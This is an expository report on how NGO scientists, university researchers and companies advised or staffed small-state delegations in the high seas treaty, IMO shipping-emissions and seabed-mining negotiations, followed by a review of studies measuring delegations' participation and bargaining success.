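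## NGO and university scientists in the high seas treaty, 2015–2026

While small island states were defending the 1.5°C limit in the climate talks, they were also helping to write a treaty on the high seas, sometimes with the same diplomats. Janine Felson, the Belizean diplomat who praised the alliance's climate advisers, led the UN working group on the treaty's hardest subject from 2017. Most of the outside help in the high seas talks came from conservation groups and university scientists.

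The UN General Assembly decided in 2015 that governments should negotiate the treaty, and governments adopted it in June 2023. It governs marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, which generally begin 200 nautical miles from the coast and cover nearly half of the Earth's surface. Diplomats call it the BBNJ Agreement, after "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction".

### Where delegates needed scientists and lawyers

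The treaty covers marine protected areas, environmental impact assessments, genetic material from sea creatures, and help for poorer countries to gain skills and equipment. In 2011 governments agreed to handle all four as a package, so that states that cared most about one would have to negotiate on the others.

A state that proposes a protected area has to show what lives there and why it needs protection. Delegates also needed scientists for impact assessment, because they had to decide how much expected harm should trigger a study in places that hardly anyone has surveyed. They agreed that an activity must be screened if it may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" or if its effects are poorly understood. It needs a full assessment if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes.

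Delegates disagreed over the legal status of genetic material from the high seas. A research ship might collect a sponge whose enzyme later becomes an ingredient in a drug, and a company can copy the enzyme's gene sequence from a database without going to sea. Many developing countries regarded such material as the common heritage of humankind, as they had seabed minerals in the 1970s. Several industrial countries held that the freedom of the high seas lets anyone collect and use it. Delegates also had to decide whether duties to share benefits would apply to sequence data and patents. By 2011, patent holders in three countries owned more than 70% of the patents on marine gene sequences.

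### Who kept coming to the talks

For *Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* (2016), Robert Blasiak and colleagues collected the participant lists of 14 regional and global meetings from 2012 to 2016. They counted how many countries in each group attended and how many sent at least one person to all four of the latest UN meetings.

| Group of states | Attended at least one of 14 meetings | Attended five or more | Same delegate at all four latest UN meetings |
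|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (mostly rich countries) | 94% | 45% | 43% |
| Group of 77 and China | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| Small island developing states | 52% | 2% | 8% |
| Least developed countries | 63% | None | 4% |

The rows overlap, since most islands and least developed countries belong to the Group of 77. Some meetings were regional, so not every country could attend all of them. The researchers allowed for this by comparing actual attendance with random patterns, and still found that islands and least developed countries attended less than chance would predict.

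The same study examined 59 journal articles on the treaty's subjects. Authors in OECD countries accounted for 98% of the authorship, and none were based in a small island state or least developed country. To get a published specialist, a delegation from one of these countries would have had to borrow one from abroad.

*The role of NGOs in negotiating the use of biodiversity* (Blasiak, Durussel and colleagues, 2017) examines the UN working group that met nine times between 2006 and 2015, before the treaty talks began. Of the 1,523 people who attended at least once, only 45 attended more than half of the meetings. About 80% of those 45 represented NGOs or highly industrialised countries, leaving about nine who represented anyone else. Government delegates told the researchers that the 45 regulars provided crucial continuity. An NGO specialist who has attended for ten years can tell a new delegate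 why a phrase is in the draft.

### How science reached a delegate

The High Seas Alliance, a coalition of conservation groups formed in 2011, briefed and lobbied delegates throughout the talks. IUCN, the conservation union that had helped with the preparatory work for the Indian Ocean whale sanctuary, commented on drafts article by article. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative (DOSI), a network of deep-sea scientists, wrote short policy briefs and spoke in the meetings.

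*Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations* (Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot, 2024) gives the fullest account of how scientific information reached delegates. The research team observed every negotiating session from 2018 to 2023 and interviewed 70 people, including 29 state delegates, 19 NGO representatives and 12 natural scientists. Delegates got their science from lunchtime events, leaflets on their desks, conversations over coffee and scientists they already knew. One delegate said of the lunchtime events, "I've picked up on some information that I've then fed to my delegation". Some scientists also wrote briefs or papers with delegates, including members of the Eritrean and Palestinian delegations, who then supported the findings in their official statements.

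The pandemic stopped formal sessions for two years. From July 2020, Belgium, Monaco and Costa Rica hosted online dialogues with the High Seas Alliance and other partners, where delegates could speak without being quoted. Officials from island states could join without travelling, though those who also covered other UN business had trouble finding the time.

Help of this kind tended to reach delegations that already had some capacity. The smallest missed the lunchtime events because they had nobody to spare. Scientists had no separate official status, so the UN registered DOSI as an NGO, the same category as campaigners and industry groups. Its members had to find their own travel money. From March 2022 the organisers left no room for side events or observers' statements. The last session ended with more than 36 hours of closed consultations, and by then a delegation that needed a scientist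 in the room had to register one as a member.

The study shows that science reached delegates, but not how much it changed the treaty. The treaty's criteria for choosing protected areas give better evidence of that. In 2007 an expert workshop in the Azores drafted seven criteria, including uniqueness, naturalness and importance for threatened species, for identifying important areas of the sea. Members of the biodiversity convention adopted them the next year. Duke University's Marine Geospatial Ecology Lab then helped regional workshops apply them, combining animal tracking data, survey records and seabed maps so officials could see which areas near their own waters might qualify. All seven criteria appear in Annex I of the 2023 treaty, some split into separate items. Governments' earlier approval of the criteria probably made them easier to accept in the treaty.

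### "Special circumstances", from Suva to Article 7

Pacific island countries wanted the whole treaty to recognise the special circumstances of small island states. The president of the talks, Rena Lee of Singapore, issued a first full draft in 2019, and the Pacific negotiators met in Suva, Fiji, that June to review it.

The Office of the Pacific Ocean Commissioner's *PIF Negotiators Meeting* (2019) summarizes the discussion and lists 22 officials from 13 island countries and 19 people from regional bodies and the University of the South Pacific, almost one adviser for each official. The advisers included a lawyer from the regional fisheries agency and Filimon Manoni, the international legal adviser of the Pacific Islands Forum's secretariat. No conservation NGO is listed, but five officials from Australia and New Zealand are, and the agenda included a session on the interests of the islands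 and those two countries in genetic resources. As in the trade talks, the islands prepared their positions partly in front of richer governments whose interests could differ from theirs.

The group found that the draft mentioned the islands' special circumstances mostly in the part on skills and technology. It wanted them recognized throughout, starting with the preamble, and suggested defining them with criteria from earlier UN texts, plus cultural ties and closeness to the high seas. The negotiators also discussed a rule against placing a "disproportionate burden" on islands. If the treaty closed a fishing ground, for example, a nearby island might lose more income than a distant fishing power. They planned to look for wording in the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, which already included a warning against shifting such a burden onto developing states.

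Fakasoa Tealei of Tuvalu, who had been in Suva, told the conference in New York that August that the draft's treatment of small islands "must be strengthened" (Office of the Pacific Ocean Commissioner, *Pacific countries push for their rights as stewards of the ocean*). Caribbean states were pressing the same point. In 2022 the Alliance of Small Island States used the conference's standard form to propose changes to Article 5, which contained the draft's general principles (AOSIS, *Submission of proposals related to the Further revised draft text*).

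The final treaty moved the principles to Article 7, and they include "full recognition of the special circumstances" of small island states and least developed countries. Under Article 25, protection measures "should not impose a disproportionate burden" on either group. The Suva meeting had also agreed to add traditional knowledge wherever the draft mentioned science, and the final text repeatedly pairs the two. The preamble refers to acting as stewards of the ocean, which a written analysis for the Parliament of Fiji (2025) calls a core position of the Pacific islands.

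The islands had less success with "adjacency", the idea that coastal states next to the high seas should have a greater say there. The Suva group expected other governments to resist the word, and adjacency did not become a principle. Neighbouring coastal states got rights to notice and consultation instead.

The advisers' role is only partly documented, because the Suva meeting was off the record and its summary does not attribute suggestions to anyone. Regional staff answered questions, and the negotiators asked them for papers, including one on how effective Pacific conservation measures had been. Clement Yow Mulalap, the legal adviser at Micronesia's UN mission, gave the presentation on traditional knowledge. The phrase about burdens came from a treaty that Pacific governments had helped to negotiate in the 1990s. So the advisers seem to have helped the islands find and place the wording,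 while the demand came from the governments. The regional bodies also kept some of their people. Manoni was still working on the treaty in 2025, by then as Pacific Ocean Commissioner.

### Protected areas or benefit sharing

Conservation groups campaigned most visibly for protected areas, while many developing states cared most about sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Blasiak and colleagues (2016) measured this difference by counting words in 115 official statements from the first preparatory session. Small island states and least developed countries talked most about genetic resources, and OECD countries referred more often to protected areas and impact assessments. Least developed countries were more than five times as likely as OECD countries to use the phrase "common heritage of mankind". An adviser paid to promote protected areas might therefore lead a small delegation away from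 its own priority, even if the advice was sound.

The way Caribbean preparations were funded gives some support to this concern. In *Participating in Negotiation of a New Ocean Treaty* (2022), Hassanali, who led for the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) on impact assessment, describes four regional workshops held between 2017 and 2022. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that campaigns for marine protection, paid for most of this work. Pew also paid for training on protected areas and impact assessment, the two subjects that conservation groups cared about most.

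Hassanali reports that the donors attached no conditions. He is a participant, but the timing supports his account, since CARICOM's statements already emphasised protected areas and impact assessment in spring 2016, almost a year before the first Pew workshop. The workshops gave negotiators time to set the region's own "red lines" and produced a standing group of Caribbean experts to advise them. CARICOM pressed for benefit sharing throughout the talks.

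In the 2017 interviews, delegates gave another answer to the charge of bias by crediting NGOs with bringing in experts, particularly on genetic resources and benefit sharing. While Belize chaired AOSIS, the alliance also commissioned its own report on small islands' capacity for genetic research. In a later paper for the alliance, Harden-Davies, Amon and colleagues (2022) examined problems with existing schemes for sharing marine science and technology with small islands. Katy Soapi of the University of the South Pacific, a co-author, had attended the Suva meeting, where negotiators toured her university's laboratories. They learned that the university had to send compounds elsewhere for detailed analysis because it lacked the equipment.

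Developing countries got less definite terms on money than conservationists got on protected areas. The treaty has a full procedure for creating protected areas, including a vote if consensus fails. It also requires monetary benefits from marine genes to be shared fairly, but leaves the method to the conference of the parties (Commonwealth Secretariat 2026). Until the parties choose a method, each developed country must pay a special fund an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. If developed countries contributed $7 million a year to the budget, the fund would receive $3.5 million, however much companies earned from marine genes.

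Conservation groups probably did not cause this imbalance. States were still disputing monetary benefits and patents in August 2022 because those with biotechnology industries resisted firm obligations. A better-briefed island delegation would have met the same resistance. The package also gave developing countries a reason to hold out, since rich countries that wanted marine parks needed their agreement.

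### Preparing for the first conference, 2025–2026

The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. It reached 100 parties in September, with Papua New Guinea, Australia and Canada among the latest (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). A preparatory commission co-chaired by Felson met three times in 2025 and 2026 to draft rules for the first conference of the parties.

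Pacific officials prepared together in Palau before the first session. Papua New Guinea then submitted the Pacific small island states' own wording for the treaty's financial rules in May 2025 (PSIDS's *Financial rules governing the funding of the Conference of the Parties* (2025)). In August the Pacific islands demanded that the voluntary fund pay for small islands and other poor states to attend the first conference (PINA's *Pacific SIDS push for funding access in High-Seas Biodiversity Treaty talks* (2025)). They also wanted separate money for Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Guyana, speaking for CARICOM, called meaningful participation by small islands "not optional".

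The fund meant to support delegates at the treaty talks had no money for the first two preparatory sessions and ran short again in 2019. Hassanali had urged CARICOM to seek compulsory contributions to the equivalent fund under the treaty, but the final text kept them voluntary. Without travel money, an island state may depend on whichever official is already in New York, or on an adviser whose fare someone else pays.

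In August 2025 Palau, speaking for AOSIS, used the special circumstances provisions the islands had won to claim places for island experts on the treaty's scientific body, according to Island Times' *Palau and Pacific islands push for equity funding* (2025). The Pacific group has also asked for a small islands unit in the secretariat. Draft rules from the March–April 2026 session would reserve one seat each for small islands and least developed countries on the conference's 17-member bureau, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026).

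The commission had more trouble with the rules for observers, which will determine how easily NGOs and scientists can keep advising delegations at meetings. Many delegations wanted to admit observers only if no party objected, which would have let a single government exclude a critic. Singapore proposed, as a compromise, that the conference make the final decision, by majority if necessary. Turkey reserved its position, and the draft rules went to the first conference with unresolved text still in brackets.

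In June 2026, Pradeep Singh, an international lawyer with 15 years' experience, described "hypocrisy" in ocean negotiations, where governments encourage small states in public but take other positions in private, according to PINA's *Pacific and Global South voices sidelined in ocean negotiations, expert says* (2026). He said that some negotiators who argue for strong protection in the high seas talks change their view on seabed mining, and that delegates often overlook Pacific and African proposals in the climate talks. Singh named no governments in these remarks, but Fiji's chief negotiator saw similar inconsistency in Antalya five months later. Advisers who follow both the high seas and mining talks can warn a small delegation when a government's positions differ.

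The first conference is due to meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. The High Seas Alliance has been publishing briefs for it since August, including one on the treaty's funding and another, written with WWF and the Natural Resources Defense Council, on the secretariat.

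## Companies in state delegations: shipping and seabed mining, 2015–2026

Representatives of some shipping and mining companies have sat in small states' delegations and spoken for those states, much as campaigners once did for Seychelles at the International Whaling Commission. Unlike the conservation groups that briefed delegates on the high seas treaty, these companies make money from the sea.

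### A ship registry in Virginia

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, whose laws apply on board. An open registry lets foreign owners use a country's flag for a fee, usually with little or no tax on their profits. Open registries had 21.6% of the world's vessels in 1970 and 71.3% of the fleet by 2015, according to *What are these countries doing here*, an article on transparency in ship registration.

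The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people, has one of the three largest ship registries. Its fleet passed 217 million gross tons in June 2026, according to International Registries (2026), the American company that runs the registry from Reston, Virginia. That is roughly an eighth of the world's merchant tonnage.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency based in London, writes the rules on ship safety and pollution. Each member has one vote, but tonnage also matters because many IMO treaties take effect only after states with a set share of the world fleet have accepted them. The IMO also deals with greenhouse gases from international shipping, which are around 3% of the world total and which governments leave out of their national plans under the Paris Agreement.

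International Registries (IRI) supplies much of the Marshallese delegation to the IMO. IRI writes in *RMI Delegation Activities at IMO* (2025) that the delegation's work "gives a voice to owners and operators" of ships under the flag. The document profiles seven delegates, who all hold the Marshallese title of deputy commissioner of maritime affairs. One became chair of the IMO's Legal Committee in March 2025, another had just finished chairing the subcommittee on cargoes, and a third has 37 years' experience with liquefied natural gas. A government this small would struggle to hire people with this experience. Shipowners and the Marshallese government probably want much the same rules on matters such as the height of guard rails.

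They are less likely to agree about climate. The capital, Majuro, stands about six feet above the sea.

### De Brum finds his seat taken

In April 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, called for a global target for shipping emissions. Marine Link's *Marshall Islands Calls for New Emissions Target* (2015) reported on his government's submission to the IMO. When he went to London to present it, he found strangers from International Registries, Inc. (IRI) behind his country's nameplate. He told a reporter two years later that he had trouble convincing "the people who were sitting in our seats, literally" that he represented the Marshall Islands.

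Climate Home's 2017 article *The tax-free shipping company that took control of a country's UN mission* gives the fullest account of the arrangement. Climate Home obtained the contracts, which became less favourable to the government as the business grew. In 1990 the government was due 75% of the registry's profits. A 1995 amendment replaced this with at most 40% of revenue, and a 2009 agreement fixed the payment at $5 million a year. Liberia's registry, about the same size, paid its government around $20 million.

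The 1995 amendment also limited the government's auditor general to the company's records of gross revenue, whereas the 1990 contract had given him access to its full accounts. The speaker of parliament said that parliament had examined neither contract.

The 1990 contract let the company take representatives to international conferences if it kept the government informed. Mattlan Zackhras, a minister, said the company had not done so, but he also suggested that past governments had failed to insist. Ministers had reason not to press, because the payment made up about a tenth of the government's income apart from aid and officials feared the registry would move to another country. The fear had some basis, because IRI had run Liberia's registry before it built up the Marshallese one.

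IRI did not answer Climate Home's questions. The European Climate Foundation, which wants tougher climate policy, paid part of the reporter's travel costs. The evidence for the contract terms doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the claims of unnamed officials deserve more caution. One such claim is that registry officials advised the government that the IMO's 2016 meeting was "technical" and unsuitable for ministers, who then cancelled their trip. It is unclear what IRI's delegates had argued about climate before 2015. They may have opposed targets, or never raised a subject that nobody in Majuro had asked them to raise.

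De Brum eventually spoke, but the IMO set no target that year. In October 2015 he called the attitude of its departing secretary-general, Koji Sekimizu, "a danger to the planet" (van Marle, 2015, *IMO Branded a ‘Danger to the Planet’*).

Government negotiators gradually took over the climate negotiations. Transport minister Mike Halferty attended in 2017, and officials sat beside IRI's staff and argued for deep emissions cuts. By November the president was saying that the registry supported climate action, according to Climate Home News' *Marshall Islands president says shipping registry supports climate action*. That month the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' main lobby, called the country's stance "inflexible & unrealistic". The complaint is fairly good evidence that the delegation was no longer repeating shipowners' positions.

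### University researchers and the first targets, 2018–2023

After the islands took back responsibility for the climate talks, they needed technical experts. IRI's engineers knew ships, but IRI's customers would have to pay for any cut in emissions, so the islands turned to universities. Researchers at University College London (UCL) modelled how quickly the world's fleet could change fuels and what this would cost. The Micronesian Center for Sustainable Transport, which grew out of work by the University of the South Pacific and the Marshallese government, prepared Pacific delegations for the talks and studied what islands need from shipping. About 90% of the Marshall Islands' food arrives by sea, so a rule that made shipping more expensive would also raise prices there.

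Before the IMO adopted its climate strategy in April 2018, David Paul, the Marshallese environment minister, said his country would "very publicly dissociate" itself from a text with no numerical target, according to Whiteman (2018). The strategy called for shipping to cut its emissions to at least 50% below the 2008 level by 2050. gCaptain's *Hapag-Lloyd To Cut 20 Percent In CO2 Emissions By 2020*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation story, attributed the agreement partly to pressure from small, remote nations such as the Marshall Islands.

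*Breaking Through* (Prehn, 2025) gives more of the credit to the working group's chair. Prehn had taken part in IMO negotiations for years and used to work for a Danish maritime industry body. He describes how the chair issued a series of informal papers and then a proposal that the group had not negotiated. The proposal did not match the preferences of the most active countries or the largest organisations, but nearly every state accepted it because the only alternative seemed to be no decision.

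The two explanations are reasonably compatible. A chair who wants near-unanimity has to guess which delegations will walk out, and Paul had told everyone what would make his delegation leave. But the target was a limited gain because the strategy was non-binding. Prehn found that the first binding rules to follow it required little more than the efficiency improvements shipping companies would have made anyway.

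In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands proposed a levy of $100 on each tonne of greenhouse gas from ships. In its 2023 strategy, the IMO aimed for net-zero emissions by or around 2050, with cuts of at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040, and promised some form of emissions pricing.

### The deal that Pacific ministers would not support

By April 2025 the islands and their allies were asking for a levy on every tonne of emissions, and the Pacific states proposed $150 a tonne. The committee instead approved the "Net-Zero Framework", which would have charged ships only for emissions above two limits on greenhouse gases per unit of energy. The limits would have started in 2028 at 4% and 17% below the 2008 average. Ships would have paid $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit and $100 a tonne for those between the two.

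A ship that burns fuel exactly as dirty as the 2008 average and emits 100 tonnes would pay $380 each for four tonnes, $100 each for 13, and nothing for the other 83, a total of $2,820. Under the islands' levy, the same ship would have paid $15,000, so the levy would have raised far more money for countries that climate change harms and given owners a stronger reason to change fuel.

RNZ's *Pacific leaders disappointed at global shipping emissions deal* (2025) reports that ministers from Fiji, the Marshall Islands, the Seychelles, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu abstained, as did Palau's representative. Simon Kofe of Tuvalu complained that the biggest economies wanted the islands to accept less, although the islands were "the ones losing the most". The vote was 63 to 16 in favour, so the abstentions did not endanger the text. Six ministers were there to give their governments' reasons,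 ten years after de Brum had to explain who he was.

Formal adoption was due that October. The United States, which had left the April talks, threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties, and mentioned sanctions on individual officials. Expert advice gives delegates little help in weighing such threats. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. It would have failed if five of the 57 had voted the other way, so a few small delegations could have changed the result.

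Shipowners still had access of their own. In November 2025 IRI's consultative council of shipowners and managers met in London. According to International Registries' *MIQC Meets in London for Discussion and Dialogue* (2025), the speakers on the framework included Sveinung Oftedal, the Norwegian who chaired the IMO's working group on greenhouse gases. Regulators routinely talk to industry, and there is nothing improper in that, but IRI also helps staff a state's delegation to the same IMO talks.

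### Shipping talks in 2026

Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework emerged largely intact from talks in early September 2026, despite American and oil-state efforts to weaken it. But a November working group ended without an agreed text. Several delegations in the group argued that mandatory payments fell outside the treaty annex that the framework was meant to amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

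The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December but did not hold the vote. Instead, it agreed on an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The start date slipped from 2027 to 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision that damaged unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later.

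The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that would later split into two, and leaves the numbers undecided. It also contains an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, under which a company that missed its target could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief (*Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026) that most of this money would go to profitable projects, and that small islands would be "the last to benefit". That seems likely if shipowners choose the projects.

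Tonga attached a statement to the draft, warning that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights" until the next session. Kofe, now Tuvalu's foreign minister, said his side was willing to take the fight elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice. By then the islands were defending a framework they had refused to support 20 months earlier, because the alternative had become worse.

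### Nauru and its mining partner

Seabed mining companies have a closer legal tie to the states whose delegations they join. A private company can apply to the International Seabed Authority only if a member state sponsors it, and that state or its nationals must effectively control the company. Sponsorship by a developing country also gives a company access to the "reserved areas", sites that the Authority keeps for developing countries and for its own mining enterprise.

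The sponsor takes on some risk in return. The company pays for damage it wrongfully causes, but the state can also be liable if it failed to pass adequate laws or monitor the work. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, once said that such costs "could, in some circumstances, far exceed the financial capacities of Nauru".

*Deep Trouble*, a Greenpeace report by Casson, Alexander and colleagues, traces the ownership of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Nauru sponsors. When NORI first applied in 2008, it was a subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, a foreign mining company. By 2011 two Nauruan foundations owned it, and NORI told the Authority it no longer had ties to anyone outside Nauru. But David Heydon, founder and chief executive of the Canadian company DeepGreen, was on NORI's board and signed its contract with the Authority. DeepGreen later acquired all of NORI and became The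 Metals Company in 2021.

In February 2019 DeepGreen's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the Authority's Council from Nauru's seat. "At DeepGreen, we don't think of ourselves as developing a mining business," he said. The head of DEME, a Belgian dredging company, then spoke from Belgium's seat and referred to "the former intervention of DeepGreen". Belgium does not lack diplomats, so a shortage of staff cannot fully explain why companies speak from state seats.

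In June 2021 Nauru used a little-known rule that gives the Authority two years to finish its mining regulations once a member asks. If the Authority misses the deadline, its Council must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" applications to mine. The African Group warned that the request would probably weaken the rules. *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind* (Roland Holst, 2023) describes a single sponsor "relaying the priorities of a private contractor" and putting pressure on the whole organisation. Barron had said publicly that he wanted the rules by the end of 2022. But Roland Holst also thinks that blaming Nauru is misplaced, because the Authority had been treating mining as the natural way to benefit humankind for years.

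The deadline passed in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. In November 2024 the company still planned to submit a Nauru-backed application the following June, according to PINA's *TMC sets June 2025 for Nauru-backed seafloor mining application* (2024). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, and The Metals Company announced that it would seek one through its American subsidiary. American law does not require a sponsoring state. Nauru had used up a good deal of goodwill by hurrying the Authority, whose permission the company no longer needed to start mining.

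The Council asked its technical commission to look into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI sued the Authority in June 2026 over "breach of due process", as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported. Nauru supported NORI's case. On 18 July the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber issued provisional orders, which the government described as a unanimous decision for NORI. They did not settle the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). (Nauru officially became Naoero that month.)

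Conservation groups sued the US ocean agency, NOAA, on 30 September for certifying the subsidiary's exploration application without publishing the documents behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

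### What the states got, and what they gave up

There is a serious case for partnerships like these. Nauru has nearly exhausted its phosphate, once its main source of income, and could never pay for a survey of the ocean floor 4,000 metres down. Without foreign partners, the areas reserved for developing countries would mostly be left to larger developing countries such as China. The Marshall Islands had little to sell to the world's shipowners except its flag. Both governments also gained delegates who knew the subject and attended every session, when they may otherwise have had no one there.

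The revenue from sponsoring a mine is modest. Nauru's terms are confidential, but Nautilus once disclosed that it had agreed to pay Tonga, another sponsor, a royalty of $1.25 per dry ton of nodules, up to three million tons a year. At that output, Tonga would receive $3.75 million a year, or less than $40 per Tongan. The terms may have changed, as The Metals Company has since announced an updated agreement with Tonga.

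A rich government can be just as dependent on its partner's figures, as Britain was. Ministers said for years that seabed mining would be worth £40 billion to the country over 30 years. The figure came from Lockheed Martin, whose subsidiary Britain sponsored, and the government had no analysis of its own. The company had multiplied the yearly revenue of a mine producing three million tons a year by 30. That makes about £440 a ton, which is the company's revenue before costs and a poor measure of what Britain would gain. At that value per ton, Tonga's royalty would be about 0.2% of what the nodules were worth.

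The stronger objection is that the company may end up deciding the state's position. A state cannot bargain hard with the company that supplies its negotiators, technical knowledge and part of its budget, especially when the company can leave. The Marshall Islands before 2015 fits the definition of capture on climate issues, since its own foreign minister had to argue for his seat. Nauru is harder to judge. By 2026 its ambassador, David Aingimea, was speaking for the country himself, and a government that wants mining income has its own reasons to defend its contractor. Still, Nauru kept backing the company after the company moved its main project elsewhere. That might be a sensible attempt to keep its share, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract.

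### Checks that a government or a conference could use

An IMO spokesman told Climate Home that the choice of representatives is "entirely down to the member states". Conferences could at least require delegates to name their employers. On a list that gave only official titles, IRI's seven deputy commissioners would look like ordinary Marshallese officials. Since 2023, the climate convention's secretariat has asked people on state badges for their employer and their relationship to the government.

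American law already requires something similar. As an agent of a foreign government, IRI must report to the US Justice Department every six months on its work and the money involved. International Registries' *Supplemental Statement* (2026) covers the period to 31 January. Climate Home took its figure for Liberia's income from documents filed with the same department, at a time when Marshallese senators had asked for IRI's accounts and could not get them.

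Disclosure does little if nobody acts on it. Ian Finley, who lives in England, had represented the Cook Islands at the IMO since 2006 and was also secretary of a tanker owners' association. DeSmog's *Cook Islands UN Negotiator Paid $700k by Shipping Industry Lobby Group* (2021) reported that he had recently backed a proposal that could have exempted an estimated 85% of shipping from emissions limits. The Cook Islands foreign ministry denied any conflict of interest. A rule could have kept him off subjects that affected the association's members and let him work on the rest, much like the division of labour the Marshall Islands reached with IRI.

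Rules on conflicts of interest need careful wording. The law of the sea convention bars members of the Seabed Authority's technical commission from having a financial interest in seabed mining, yet Casson and colleagues found that some members worked for contractors. Many contractors are state agencies, so a member who works for one can argue that he draws a salary but has no stake in the profits. The ban also does not cover national delegates, such as Barron in 2019.

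Governments can write other protections into the contract, including full audit rights, a duty to report before and after each conference, and a vote in parliament. The Marshall Islands' 1990 contract included the first two. The government gave up most of the audit rights five years later and did not enforce the duty to report.

Sending a minister is the simplest check, and it made the most visible difference in London. But it is expensive, and a minister who visits once a year depends on someone else to read the papers between visits. If the company's staff read them, they also decide which meetings to call technical.

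## Studies that measure the effect on outcomes, 2009–2026

Most evidence on borrowed expertise comes from accounts of single negotiations, often written by people who took part. A few researchers have compared many states or many negotiations. Their results are easier to interpret if three possible effects are kept separate: advisers can help a delegation attend and speak, they can help it get its wording into a text, and that text can change what governments do. Researchers have measured participation fairly well and influence over wording poorly. Nearly all the comparative evidence on governments' later conduct comes from trade disputes.

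### Attending and speaking

Klöck and Castro found that, on average, 27 of the 112 small countries in their data missed each technical climate session and 13 missed each COP, although almost all attended the most recent COPs. Some of the most experienced delegates, who had attended nearly every meeting since the start, belonged to delegations of only a handful of people. A few of these veterans were probably advisers, since the calculation included advisers.

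Larger delegations do not always speak more. In *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations*, Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2023) studied the sessions where governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. The pandemic moved most of these sessions online in 2021 and 2022, which let the researchers compare them with the in-person sessions of 2013 and 2014. Climate change had also become more prominent between the two rounds, so they adjusted for this using the one report that governments approved in person both times. If a country's delegation grew by three for the online sessions and by two for the in-person one, they attributed one extra delegate to the online format.

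The online format added about two delegates per country on average. It also brought in 25 governments that had missed the earlier round, including small islands, but 31 others dropped out. Larger delegations generally spoke more, except those from the Pacific, East Asia and Latin America, where the sessions often ran through the night local time. The researchers counted speeches using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summaries, which leave some out.

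Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, asked whether the small islands' alliance had held together as the climate agenda grew. They coded 176 written submissions by the alliance and its members, the participant lists of 16 meetings, and the statements delegates made in open sessions from late 2007 to late 2009. They counted keywords to measure how much of the islands' written argument came from the alliance as a group.

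| Period | References to cutting emissions made by the group | References to adaptation made by the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Members writing on their own mostly repeated the joint position, so the coalition does not seem to have been breaking up, despite the fall. The group asked rich countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020, for example, and the Maldives asked for 45%. A Samoan delegate thought low-lying Tuvalu should have room to speak for itself because its warnings carried more weight than Samoa's.

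By contrast, the alliance never made a joint submission on paying countries to reduce deforestation. Papua New Guinea, which has large forests, wanted to sell the resulting credits on carbon markets, and Tuvalu, which has hardly any, opposed this. Kevin Conrad led for Papua New Guinea and Ian Fry for Tuvalu. The countries' interests adequately explain the dispute, but the two men may have intensified it.

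Betzold and colleagues remark in an endnote that the most active members tended to be those that invited skilled outsiders, and name Fry, Conrad and a lawyer from FIELD on Micronesia's delegation. This is about the closest any of these studies comes to linking advisers with activity. Three examples cannot show whether the advisers or the activity came first, since a government that already wants to speak has more reason to recruit an expert. The researchers also saw only public statements, so they could not tell what members conceded to each other in private.

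In a newer project, *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations*, Tarlea, Castro and colleagues are combining speeches, submissions, leadership posts and press briefings from 1995 to 2023 into one index of participation, which may improve on earlier studies. They expect experienced delegates to make a small delegation more visible, but their conference abstract gives no results.

### How close the text came to each state's position

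Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, went further and tried to measure who got what they wanted. A research team interviewed delegates from 56 countries in 2009 and 2010 and asked them to place their country's position on eight issues, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. On adaptation money, 0 meant voluntary private finance and 100 meant that rich countries had to pay about $100 billion a year. Weiler then placed the outcome, the Cancún Agreements of December 2010, on the same scales and calculated a score for each country and issue:

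success = 100 × (1 − distance between position and outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

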